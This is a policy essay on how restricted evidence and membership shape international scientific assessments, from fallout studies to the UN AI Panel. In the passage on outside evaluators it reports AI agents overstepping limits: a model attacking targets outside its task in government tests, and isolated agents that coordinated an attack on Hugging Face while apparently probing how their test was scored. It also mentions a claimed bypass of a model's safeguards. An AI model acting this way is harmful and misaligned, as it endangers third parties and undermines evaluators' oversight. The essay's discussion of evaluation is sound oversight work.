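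Adan's arguments about commitment and rival coalitions carry over better. The IPCC's experience suggests that governments are more likely to use an assessment in later negotiations if they trusted the process that produced it. But her examples cannot show how often exclusion backfires. She names two cases in which an agreement led by a few countries failed and two in which rules that began with a few countries spread. She says only that exclusion "seemingly" caused the failures.

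Her prediction that capabilities would spread has been partly right. Over a billion people now use conversational AI every week, and anyone can download and adapt open-weight models. But only 13 notable models came from outside the United States and China in 2025. Many countries will therefore face risks from systems they can run but could not have built, which makes evaluation skills particularly useful to them. The UN AI Panel cites a finding that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, take no part in major discussions on AI governance.

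### The June 2026 suspension

On 12 June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Both are the same underlying model, which Anthropic had released to the public with safeguards as Fable 5 and to fewer customers, with some of the safeguards removed, as Mythos 5. According to The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, this was the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model. Earlier controls had mostly limited sales of advanced chips and other AI hardware.

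The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, and took effect immediately. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans. The Indian Express' *You might not be able to use Anthropic's Fable 5. Here's why* reports that Amazon's cloud service also had to withdraw them in all regions.

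Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company believed that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and use the model to find software flaws. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration and said it revealed only minor, previously known flaws that other public models could also find. The company supported giving the government power to block unsafe models, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. This account of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in playing down the problem.

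The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company had agreed to search for security weaknesses and deal with them, to help set standards for later models, and to tell the American government about malicious use. *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) describes the episode as an 18-day suspension that the executive imposed and reversed at its own discretion, without a statutory process. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI was also asked to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

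The suspension is a clear case of one country's decision affecting users everywhere, and it strengthens Adan's argument that those affected should have a say. It is weaker evidence for regional balance on a scientific panel, since a balanced panel could not have overruled the order or kept its members' access to the models. The order would have cut off the panel's foreign members, and in practice Americans lost access too. To keep testing, a panel would need access agreements with both the developers and the governments that can overrule them.

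Expertise outside the United States would still have helped in judging the dispute. Anthropic said Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, so the British government had some knowledge of its own to check the competing claims against. Governments without access to such testing had to rely on Anthropic's account or Washington's decision.

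## Evidence that cannot be published

Few people outside Anthropic and the American government could examine the demonstration behind the Fable 5 order. An assessment that followed the IPCC's rules would have had to ignore it, because those rules depend on reviewers in any country being able to read the authors' sources. Much of the other evidence on AI, nuclear war and engineered pathogens is also restricted, so some sceptics conclude that a broad panel cannot assess these risks properly.

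### How openness supports inclusion at the IPCC

Open expert review works only if reviewers can look up what the authors cite. An IPCC author who wants to use a document that isn't publicly available must send a copy to the staff who support the Working Group, and the co-chairs give it to any reviewer who asks. The IPCC does not accept results shared only in personal communications. Its secretariat keeps the unpublished documents after the report comes out, in case someone alleges a mistake. The IPCC also publishes the reviewers' names, affiliations and countries.

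These rules let a wider range of participants catch errors. In its 2007 report, the IPCC said that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. Critics traced the citation to a campaign group's report and from there to a magazine interview, and in January 2010 the IPCC admitted that the estimate was poorly substantiated. If the source had been classified, glaciologists could still have argued that such thick ice does not melt so fast, but they could not have shown where the figure came from.

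### Three reasons for withholding evidence

Governments classify evidence because an enemy could use it, or because publishing it would reveal how they obtained it. They usually give security clearance only to their own citizens and share some secrets with close allies. A government that withholds evidence for either reason will therefore care about a panel member's nationality, however honest or expert the person is.

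Companies keep evidence confidential to protect themselves from competitors, and sometimes from lawsuits or regulators. They can show it to outsiders under contract, and they mostly care whether the outsider works for a rival. But the contract may let the company decide what the outsider publishes. Commercial secrets lose value as products age, so a panel could negotiate for publication after a delay.

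Scientists may also withhold a finding because spreading it would be dangerous. In 2011, Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as the risk that true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. One example is a method for making a disease more contagious. The number of readers matters more here than their nationality, since each additional reader might misuse the information or leak it. Publication cannot be undone, and a dangerous method may stay dangerous for decades. However, an assessment can often leave out the method and report only the conclusion, which is all that most policymakers need.

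A document can be secret for more than one reason. A developer's tests of whether its model could help someone make a weapon may contain dangerous details, reveal the company's methods and interest an intelligence agency. Danger is also an easy excuse for hiding something embarrassing. A panel should therefore ask which part of a document is dangerous and request the rest.

Deciding who may read a dangerous finding is difficult. In late 2011, an American biosecurity board advised two journals to omit the methods from papers on bird flu viruses that researchers had altered to spread between mammals. Only scientists who needed the full papers would receive them, but nobody had a system for choosing those scientists. A WHO meeting in February 2012 concluded that it would be better to publish the papers in full after a delay, and the American board accepted revised versions the following month.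 The research had used virus strains from Indonesia and Vietnam, where bird flu had killed people, so a list of approved readers drawn up in Washington might have left out scientists in the countries most exposed.

### The case against broad panels

The argument that restriction rules out broad inclusion has three premises:

1. A panel can judge a risk well only if its members see the main evidence.
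2. Those who hold the evidence will show it only to a few people they trust.
3. A broad panel includes people they do not trust.

The panel must then either do without the evidence or divide into members who have seen it and members who have to trust their account of it. If the second group is mostly people from the Global South, regional balance becomes a formality, because those members sign findings they could not check.

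Larger groups are also more likely to leak. If, for illustration, each member independently has a 2% chance of leaking a secret, a group of ten has an 18% chance of at least one leak (1 − 0.98¹⁰) and a group of 40 has a 55% chance. This supports keeping the group of readers small, but a small group can still include people from several continents.

The premises hold better for some risks than for others. International bodies on radiation, chemical weapons, new pathogens and nuclear war have all faced restricted evidence, and some obtained more of it than others.

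### Fallout and the UN radiation committee

In the mid-1950s, the countries that tested nuclear weapons also held much of the data on fallout, the radioactive material that tests scatter around the world. The United States and seven other countries proposed that the UN set up a committee of scientists from 11 countries to study fallout. The UN General Assembly's *Effects of atomic radiation* (1955) records the governments' debate over the committee's membership that November. Pierson Dixon of the United Kingdom wanted a small committee of the most experienced scientists, and said that geography "should not be the dominant consideration in so exceptional a case".

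The Indian delegate, V. K. Krishna Menon, warned against creating an "oligarchy" in atomic energy. He thought that countries not committed in the field might be best qualified to examine the facts, though he did not accuse Soviet or American scientists of bias. José Trujillo of Ecuador, speaking for the Latin American delegations, complained that the draft gave English-speaking countries four seats and Latin America one. He asked for Argentina, Mexico, Belgium and Egypt to join, and insisted that their scientists were as good as those from the 11 countries on the list.

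The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 3 December 1955, with all four additional countries on the United Nations Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation. The committee held its first session the following March, with members from 15 countries.

The committee could not demand data, so it relied on what governments and international organisations chose to send. The US Atomic Energy Commission supplied fallout measurements, trained laboratory staff and provided standard materials so that laboratories could compare their results. One early American submission analysed daily samples from 26 stations in the United States and 62 elsewhere. But the commission kept much of its research on people and animals secret. Politics also restricted the evidence, because the draft covered only information from members of the UN or its specialised agencies, which left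 out the People's Republic of China. Menon objected that a study of radiation had to cover the whole world.

Fallout landed everywhere, which helped the broader committee because scientists in countries without nuclear weapons could measure it in local soil, milk and human bones. The testing countries could hide their bomb designs and some of their medical research, but not the fallout itself. The first premise was therefore only partly true, and members from more countries could supply evidence as well as ask for it.

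According to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the committee's 1958 and 1962 reports laid the scientific grounds for the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. The IAEA is not a fully independent source, since it and the committee both belong to the UN family of organisations, and the Cuban missile crisis and public protest also pushed governments towards a treaty. It is reasonable to credit the committee with giving rival governments a common account of the science, but not with causing the ban.

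The historian Nestor Herran describes the strategies and intelligence techniques that governments used to control the committee's debates and public image. His *From unscare to UNSCEAR* (2013) also traces how the committee's scientists formed an international network that aspired to political independence. Both could happen at once, since a government may try to manage a meeting at which its own scientists learn to trust foreign colleagues. Yasuhito Sasaki, a later chairman quoted by the UN information office UNIS Vienna, recalled that governments were at first "very hesitant to talk about radiation" but exchanged information at the committee's meetings.

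The committee had much less success when one country held nearly all the evidence. According to Physics World, the committee's chief, Giovanni Silini, called in August 1986, a few months after the Chernobyl reactor accident, for a long-term study like the one of atomic bomb survivors. An article for the AAUP (the American Association of University Professors) reports that Soviet officials at first refused such requests, saying that the accident had harmed only the two dozen firefighters who died of acute radiation poisoning and that they were already monitoring people nearby. Scientists abroad could collect data on fallout in milk themselves, but not the medical records of people living near the reactor.

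The committee now has 31 member states. In *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, a United Nations University policy brief, Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025) count the exclusion of other countries among the committee's drawbacks and note that the Global North dominated its early work. They think it kept its authority partly because it evaluates radiation and leaves safety standards to others. This separation may also make governments more willing to send it data, because it cannot penalise them for what the data reveal.

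### Chemical weapons

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the 1993 treaty banning such weapons, separates its scientific advisers from its site inspectors. Its director-general appoints the 25 members of its Scientific Advisory Board, who are experts from member states but serve in a personal capacity rather than as delegates. They work largely from published science and publish their reports.

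Relying on public evidence has left the board ignorant of something important at least once. A former Soviet chemist, Vil Mirzayanov, described a secret family of nerve agents called Novichoks. Before the treaty's 2013 review conference, the board said it had too little information to comment on their existence or properties. In 2018, German media reported that German intelligence had obtained a sample in the 1990s and told some allies. Broader membership might not have helped the board, because the governments that knew more had chosen not to tell it.

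In March 2018, attackers poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok nerve agent. Britain invited the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to check its findings. The OPCW's team took samples, and independent laboratories that had passed its proficiency tests confirmed the substance Britain had identified. The OPCW published a summary but gave the chemical's name and structure only in a classified report available to its member states. This kept dangerous details from the public while letting governments hostile to Britain inspect the result. In November 2019, member states agreed to add Novichok agents to the Chemical Weapons Convention's list of controlled chemicals.

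Secrecy still made the result easier to dispute. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, claimed that a Swiss laboratory had found a different chemical. The OPCW replied that the chemical came from a control sample, which its staff had added to test the laboratories' accuracy. Most readers could not inspect the full report, so they had to decide whose description to believe.

The inspectors' work is stronger evidence against the second premise. They come from many countries and enter military and industrial sites, under strict confidentiality rules, to verify that governments comply with the treaty. A government can reject a particular inspector in advance, and in some inspections it can cover sensitive equipment unrelated to the treaty. Holders of secrets will therefore show them to foreigners under some conditions, but here governments had accepted a legal duty to do so. No comparable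 treaty obliges AI developers or their governments to admit inspectors.

### The origins of Covid-19

WHO set up its Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens in 2021, after an open call for experts. It had 27 members from different countries, including a Chinese scientist. Their main task was to advise on how to investigate any new disease, but Covid-19 took up much of their attention.

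The group published its conclusions on Covid-19 in June 2025. Most of the available evidence suggested that the virus had passed to people from animals, either directly from bats or through another species. But the group could not investigate or exclude a laboratory accident because China had not provided the information it had requested. The missing information included hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, more detail on animals sold at markets in Wuhan, and the work and safety conditions at the city's laboratories. WHO had also asked other governments for their intelligence reports on the virus's origin.

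The members did not all agree. One resigned shortly before publication, and three asked the group to remove their names from the report.

Restricted access to evidence badly damaged this assessment, but a narrower panel would not have done better. A group of only American and European scientists would have had no greater claim to hospital records in Wuhan, and Beijing would have found it easier to dismiss. Having a Chinese member didn't get the panel those records either. Appointing a scientist from a country may improve its government's attitude to a panel, but the scientist cannot release records that the government withholds.

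### The panel on nuclear war

In December 2024, the UN General Assembly voted to create a 21-member scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war. The secretary-general appointed its members in 2025, and they are due to report in 2027. Britain, France and Russia, which all have nuclear weapons, voted against creating it. The panel can invite governments to contribute data but cannot require it.

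Nuclear-armed governments keep their targets and war plans secret, but much of what the panel studies does not depend on them. Xia and colleagues estimated food losses without secret information, and anyone with enough computing power can repeat such a calculation or change its assumptions. A panel working this way reports what would happen in each scenario without judging which is most likely.

The panel can publicly assess the consequences of a nuclear war without classified information, and scientists from countries without nuclear weapons can contribute on equal terms. Secrecy would hurt the panel more if it tried to estimate the chance of a war or the damage from one government's actual plans. Classified studies of how cities burn, if governments have them, might narrow the dispute over soot. The panel has not yet produced any results to judge it by.

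### What AI developers keep to themselves

AI developers hold more of the important evidence than the nuclear powers did in the 1950s, when other countries could collect fallout themselves. A company can publish a detailed description of a model and still withhold the model's weights, most of its training data, unfavourable or unfinished tests, and records of how people and agents have used it. The company may have good reasons to withhold some of this, since test results can contain dangerous information about biology or hacking, and user records contain private conversations.

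Outsiders can test a model the public can use, but not the version from before the company added safeguards, or a model it has not released. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) criticised the interim International AI Safety Report for having no way to use classified or proprietary data. It also warned that legal worries, competition and conflicts of interest could affect which data companies share. A panel that simply accepted confidential documents from developers would therefore see more evidence, but might not get a fairer picture.

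Test results are weaker evidence when a developer chooses which ones to publish. Suppose a safe model passes each of a developer's tests 90% of the time and a dangerous one passes half the time, with independent results. If the developer names three tests in advance and the model passes them all, the odds that it is safe rise almost sixfold (0.9³ ÷ 0.5³ = 5.8). Now suppose the developer runs ten tests and publishes three passes. A dangerous model would pass at least three of the ten about 95% of the time, so the same three results barely change the odds. An assessor who does not know how many tests the developer ran cannot tell these cases apart.

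### Outside evaluators by late 2026

Outsiders had gained much more access by the autumn of 2026, though developers still granted most of it by choice. Britain's AI Security Institute could test some models before release. It tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable public model, with the company's filters against cyberattacks switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that the model completed an attack nobody had asked for, on targets outside its task, in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A panel that could use only the public version, which refuses advanced cyber requests, would not have found this.

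Evaluators have also seen records of an incident after it happened. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a security test broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The next month, METR, an American non-profit that tests AI systems, published a brief independent investigation. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test would score them, rather than to steal the answers. Nobody could have learned this only from what Hugging Face saw of the attack.

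In September 2026, Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed that developers accept embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within the company instead of testing a finished product from a distance. He committed Anthropic to this whether or not its competitors followed. The news agency ANI reported that month that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged to match the commitment. At the end of September, six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a voluntary agreement with the White House that provides for external auditors. The agreement cannot be enforced in court.

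Embedded evaluators could solve much of the selection problem, because someone inside the company can find out which tests its staff ran but did not report. How much the public learns will depend on who chooses and pays the evaluators, which records they can open, and whether they may publish findings the company dislikes. An evaluator who needs the company's permission to publish each finding can still warn the company, but is of limited use to an international panel.

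This access is also geographically concentrated, since the testers in these cases belong to a British government body and an American non-profit. The commitments make it easier for outsiders to see what happens inside a developer, but embedding evaluators does not in itself ensure that any of them come from Africa, Latin America or South Asia.

### Vetting people instead of countries

A panel could appoint members from any country and vet those who need to see restricted evidence by checking their background, employers, financial interests and record of keeping confidences. For commercial secrets and information hazards, vetting fits the reason for restriction better than a nationality rule does. A Kenyan virologist with no commercial ties and long experience of handling dangerous material is a safer reader than an American virologist who advises a drug company and is careless with files.

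Vetting can't replace nationality as a condition for seeing state secrets, because governments treat citizenship as part of the vetting. It can fail for commercial evidence too, since the American order of June 2026 covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, whom the company already trusted.

If American agencies vetted every applicant, they might turn down most of those from countries they distrust, and selection by nationality would return without anyone announcing it. Governments could instead agree on common standards for an international secretariat to apply, with each keeping a limited right to object to particular people, as OPCW members can with inspectors. That would take time to negotiate, and a government that objected freely could still shut out a whole region.

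For a large panel, the most workable arrangement is probably to have a small vetted subgroup read the restricted evidence. The whole panel would choose, say, five members from different regions and employers, who would also question the people who hold the evidence and report to their colleagues how far it supports each finding. Five readers are less likely to leak than 40, and choosing them from different backgrounds makes a shared blind spot less likely. The other members would still have to trust the subgroup, but they would have chosen its members. Embedded evaluators could answer the subgroup's questions in person, if their contracts allowed it.

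Restricting evidence always weakens review somewhat. Reviewers without access can check whether a conclusion fits public knowledge, but they cannot find an error in a table they have not seen. Vetted readers may also become reluctant to criticise a company that can withdraw their access.

### What readers need to know

An assessment that uses restricted evidence should first state what the public evidence supports, and then how the restricted evidence changed the conclusion. Readers who distrust the subgroup that reviewed the restricted evidence can then set aside its contribution and keep the rest. The IPCC bases its confidence ratings on evidence and agreement. Outsiders cannot easily judge either when the studies are secret, so a finding that rests on secret studies needs its own label.

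The authors should also say why the evidence is restricted, who read it, who chose those readers and whether the holder could change the text before publication. If they cite a developer's test, they should report how many related tests the developer ran, or that it refused to tell them. WHO's group on pathogen origins was right to list the data China had not supplied, because readers could see that a lack of evidence for a laboratory accident did not show that none had happened.

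Authors can also arrange for some of the evidence to be checked later. The IPCC's secretariat already stores unpublished sources, and a panel on AI could leave confidential documents with a similar custodian. Commercial material could become public after an agreed number of years, and a new group of vetted readers could re-examine anything still dangerous to publish. A company would then know that someone might eventually check what it told the panel against its own records.

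## Inclusion in the two international assessments of AI

The International AI Safety Report and the UN AI Panel both rely mainly on published evidence, so they have largely avoided the question of which participants may see secrets. A small team, most of whom work in North America and Europe, writes the Safety Report with advice from many countries. The UN AI Panel's 40 members, who come from 37 countries, write its report themselves. Both published reports in 2026, which allows a rough comparison of what broad membership adds.

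### The Safety Report's writers and advisers

Britain commissioned the International AI Safety Report at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, with the support of 28 countries and the European Union. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Pouget and colleagues note that the British government set the first edition's procedures on its own and gave the chair full editorial control.

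Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second edition. They say they had full discretion over the content and that Bengio has ultimate responsibility for it. Specialists review early drafts. A combined draft then goes to an advisory panel, 24 senior researchers, and nearly 50 companies and civil society organisations. The companies include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, whose products the report assesses. The writers adopt the reviewers' suggestions where they think it appropriate.

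More than 100 experts contributed to the Safety Report. The advisory panel accounts for most of the geographical range, with nominees from 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the European Union, but its members give only technical feedback. Of the 33 people named as writers, about a third work at American institutions and most of the rest in Britain, Canada or the European Union. One works for Concordia AI, which is based in Beijing, but none lists an affiliation in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. By the IPCC's standard, which requires developing-country authors on each chapter team, the Safety Report is much less inclusive than its list of nominating countries suggests.

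An adviser from Kenya or Brazil can still point out a mistake or a missing topic, but the writers decide what to do about it. In the interim version, advisers could also record their dissent. Ireland's representative did so, complaining that the general tone was "excessively negative".

### How the UN chose its panel

The General Assembly created the UN AI Panel by consensus in August 2025. Its job is to write an annual report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI and present it to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum open to all member states. The panel may not prescribe policy.

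According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries answered an open call for panel members in the autumn of 2025. The secretary-general recommended 40 of them, and the General Assembly appointed them for three years. The main criterion was expertise in AI or a related field. Selection also considered discipline, gender, geography, the balance between developing and developed countries, and nominations from governments. No country could have more than two members. The panel has 19 women and 21 men, who serve in a personal capacity and must disclose their interests. UN staff support them but do not review or approve their findings.

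This design keeps the IPCC's emphasis on regional balance but drops its government review and approval. Developing countries had wanted something closer to the IPCC. Tony Oweke represented a bloc of 134 of them in UN negotiations on AI. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, he recounts that the bloc wanted governments to have some say in how the panel was run and a larger role in nominating experts. Countries in the Global North firmly opposed any channel for government influence. The final design gave the Global South seats for its scientists but not the government role it had sought.

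Governments could not agree on detailed rules of procedure either, so they left the panel to write its own. At the IPCC, a plenary of all member governments sets these rules.

The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, as co-chairs. It published a preliminary report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. The Safety Report's second edition took about a year from the start of planning, compared with five to seven years for an IPCC assessment.

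Unlike the Safety Report's writers, the panel has left wide consultation with outside experts for later because it worked quickly. A thorough review would probably have caught some errors. For example, the executive summary of the United Nations report says that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, but the main text gives the figure as roughly 60%, for the United States only, and compares 2018 with 1940.

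### Members by region and by country

The table sorts both groups by the UN's regional groups of member states. "Western Europe and others" includes Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Israel, Türkiye and, in this count, the United States.

| Regional group | Members of the UN AI Panel | Countries that nominated Safety Report advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 8 | 3 |
| Asia-Pacific | 10 | 9 |
| Eastern Europe | 3 | 1 |
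| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 | 3 |
| Western Europe and others | 15 | 13 |
| Total | 40 | 29 |

The clearest difference is Africa's share, which is 20% of the UN AI Panel and 10% of the countries that nominated Safety Report advisers. The panel also has members from 17 countries that the Safety Report does not list. Seven are African, and the others include Russia, Iran, Pakistan and the United States. Nine of the nominating countries, including Indonesia, Kenya and Ukraine, have no member on the panel.

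Together the two bodies draw on 46 countries, less than a quarter of the UN's membership. The UN's trade and development agency found that 118 countries were absent from major discussions on AI governance and that fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. Adding scientists to a panel does little to change these figures, because panel members do not represent their governments. The Global Dialogue could do more, since every government can attend.

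Only four of the UN AI Panel's 40 members come from the United States and China, which have 90% of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters. The panel's report also names AI models or projects in France, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, which have one member each. Even counting these countries, only ten members come from places the panel associates with building large models.

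But counting nationalities understates the industry's presence. Oweke found that four members have their main job at a large American technology company. Only two members are American, so at least two of the four are citizens of other countries.

### The vote in the General Assembly

The United States asked for a recorded vote on the appointments, held on 12 February 2026. UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026) reports 117 votes in favour, two against (the United States and Paraguay) and two abstentions (Tunisia and Ukraine). The American representative called the panel and the Global Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and told the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid.

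Washington objected mainly to the UN's involvement in AI, so a different list of experts would probably not have satisfied it. The United States already had two members on the panel, the most any country could have. As with the IPCC, which the United States left, having American scientists on the panel did not secure the government's support.

Ukraine's abstention shows that wider membership can also reduce support. Its representative expressed "serious reservations" about the Russian expert, who he said had close links with Russian institutions and helped to manage a state-owned bank. Ukraine had otherwise joined a European statement welcoming the panel.

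Most of the governments that spoke liked the balance of the membership. Mexico praised its mix of disciplines, regions and levels of technological development. Uruguay, speaking for a large group of developing countries and China, regretted the call for a vote. China asked the panel to treat capacity-building as a core issue. Britain wanted the members to agree on and publish procedures for using evidence and handling differences of opinion.

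A vote of 117 to two is good evidence that governments accept the panel's right to exist, but weaker evidence that they will rely on its findings, because nobody had yet seen any. About 70 member states did not vote.

### What the two reports cover

The Safety Report's second edition has more than 130 pages of main text, and the UN AI Panel's preliminary report has fewer than 40. The table compares how much space each gives to particular topics.

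| Topic | International AI Safety Report, 2026 | UN AI Panel's preliminary report |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Own section | Two-page case study and shorter passages |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Own section | Listed as a gap in the evidence |
| Loss of control over AI | Own section | Part of the sections on AI agents and security |
| Managing the risks of advanced models | Chapter of about 50 pages | Part of a three-page section on governance |
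| Jobs | Own section | Part of a section on the economy |
| Uses in health, education and farming | No section | Own section |
| Human rights and democracy | Section on influence and manipulation | Own section |
| Languages, cultures and child safety | No section | Own section |
| Environmental damage | No section | Part of a section on security and the environment |

The UN AI Panel's wider membership does not necessarily explain why it covers more topics than the Safety Report. Before anyone applied to join, the General Assembly had told the panel to cover opportunities as well as risks. Bengio and his co-writers limited the Safety Report to emerging risks from the most capable systems, partly to complement the UN's work. The 2025 edition, which Bengio also chaired, had covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, so a body can write about these subjects without members from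 37 countries.

Membership more plausibly affected the choice of examples. The UN AI Panel reports that machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and intravenous antibiotics into intravenous insecticides. It describes a trial with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye, in which an ordinary chatbot raised scores in practice sessions by 48% but lowered them in later testing. It also estimates that 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the Global South have had their images turned into sexualised deepfakes. The panel has an Ethiopian and a Turkish member, who may have suggested the first two cases, but the report does not credit passages to individuals.

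Members' research interests may have mattered as much as their nationality. The panel says that over 1,000 languages have the foundations for inclusion in AI systems but remain unserved, a claim from a paper co-written by Anna Korhonen, its Finnish member. It also cites a study on improving AI in African languages co-written by Tuka Alhanai, the member from the United Arab Emirates. A panel with the same regional balance but no language specialists might have said much less about languages.

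The two reports share contributors, and one cites the other, so their agreement on a point should not count as independent confirmation. Bengio chairs one body and co-chairs the other, and two more members of the UN AI Panel, Teresa Ludermir of Brazil and Bernhard Schölkopf of Germany, are senior advisers to the Safety Report. Both reports describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments must act on thin evidence or wait until it may be too late. The UN AI Panel cites the Safety Report for this point and for the claim that assurances about safety depend largely on developers' goodwill.

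The bodies also differ in mandate, time available, report length and review, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of membership on accuracy. A better test would be to have two groups with different members answer the same question from the same evidence, and to compare the drafts they wrote before the groups met.

### Criticisms of the preliminary report

A week after the preliminary report came out, Tucker and colleagues, of Umeå University in Sweden, argued that the panel had not shown it was independent of governments or industry. One of them, Virginia Dignum, had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so the criticism does not come from opponents of the idea.

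Critics thought it unclear whether governments could filter the UN AI Panel's conclusions. The UN had already ruled out any UN review or approval of the findings in its *FAQ*, and the panel states that it had full discretion over the content. The complaint about money is stronger. The panel names its donors as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but does not publish the amounts or any conditions. Members disclose their interests to the UN, but the public cannot read the declarations. Tucker and colleagues want itemised declarations for each member, like those of the European Medicines Agency. This would go further than the IPCC, which keeps its authors' forms confidential and has a committee review them. The UN AI Panel has good reason to do more than the IPCC because four of its members work for large technology companies.

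They also worry that the panel's secretariat sits in the UN's digital technology office, which has its own policy aims. Oweke reports that member states had not wanted that office to hold the role. One partial safeguard is that the three people who helped with editing and drafting answered to the panel on content.

The criticism about disagreement is largely right. The General Assembly asked the panel to record scientific disagreements as well as consensus, but the report presents a "broad consensus" and adds only that no member need endorse every point. Readers cannot tell which points members disputed or how many members disputed them. The report does describe disagreement among outside experts. The economic forecasts it cites, for example, range from a productivity gain of under 1% over ten years to a tenfold rise in output under full automation. It also notes that forecasters in one large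 survey disagreed mostly about how labour markets would absorb AI and much less about how fast AI would advance. The panel could report its own members' differences in the same way.

Tucker and colleagues also point out that the panel criticises developers for testing their own products and then relies heavily on evidence from developers or groups close to them. The panel's case study on cyberattacks supports this, since it draws mainly on Anthropic's own account of how its Mythos model found old flaws in widely used software, including one that had lasted 27 years. But some of the case study comes from Mozilla, which used the model to look for flaws in its Firefox browser and fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Labelling each claim by who produced the evidence would have let readers see which claims came from the developer and which from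 a user of the model.

Their last main criticism is that the report emphasises frontier AI and catastrophic risk at the expense of the everyday harms and inequalities that existing systems cause. They add that this emphasis matches the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members. The report's structure doesn't support the criticism. Of the eight themes in its overview of the evidence, only one, on AI agents, deals mainly with loss of control and similar dangers. Three deal with the concentration of AI and unequal capacity, and others cover human rights and the spread of false information.

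The complaint fits the publicity better. In the United Nations (2026) press release, Bengio warned that science cannot guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm. But Ressa, whose background is in journalism and press freedom, also spoke of risks "to our species", so the emphasis was not Bengio's alone. Tucker and colleagues have a stronger case when they say that the panel should explain how it chose and ranked its topics.

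Bradley McNeil, a doctoral researcher at McMaster University in Canada, makes a different objection in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It* (2026). He argues that the panel warns about the power of a few companies while encouraging poorer countries to adopt AI quickly. A country might build its own data centres and still depend on Nvidia's chips, Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud services and OpenAI's models. He thinks the panel treats exclusion from the AI economy as the problem and does not recommend reforms that would redistribute control.

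The panel could reply that it warned that countries relying on foreign models may lose practical control over them, and that its mandate forbids it to prescribe policy. But it does favour some policies, suggesting that a proposed global fund for AI may help and calling a UN-based platform for dialogue a "promising option". Its many members from the Global South did not prevent McNeil's criticism, because people from poorer countries can also disagree about whether wider access to AI is worth greater dependence on foreign companies.

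### The proposal for two reports

The Carnegie proposal for several complementary bodies instead of a single IPCC for AI grew out of a workshop that Carnegie and an AI governance programme at Oxford held in July 2024. Pouget and colleagues identified a problem of scope as well as the tension between inclusion and speed. Many countries care more about missing AI's economic benefits than about the dangers of the most advanced systems, so a narrow report would not interest them, while a broader one would give governments more to disagree about. They also warned that governments involved in the drafting might weaken the text, especially on uncertain forecasts.

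They therefore proposed two reports. Governments would help write the UN's report, which would cover a wide range of benefits and risks over a cycle of several years. Independent scientists would write a separate annual report on the risks of advanced AI, and governments would at most endorse its questions. The two would share some advisers and staff but publish separately, so that a dispute in one could not hold up the other.

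*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025), a report for the World Internet Conference, called for a framework centred on the UN and presented the IPCC as a blueprint for assessing AI's risks. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-led that work, had also signed the two-report paper. The two papers' positions are compatible if the UN uses the independent report as one of its sources.

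The two assessments' topics closely match the proposed division. The UN AI Panel covers benefits and a wide range of harms, while the Safety Report has narrowed to advanced AI. Some people work on both, as Pouget and colleagues recommended, and the UN has a nominee among the Safety Report's advisers.

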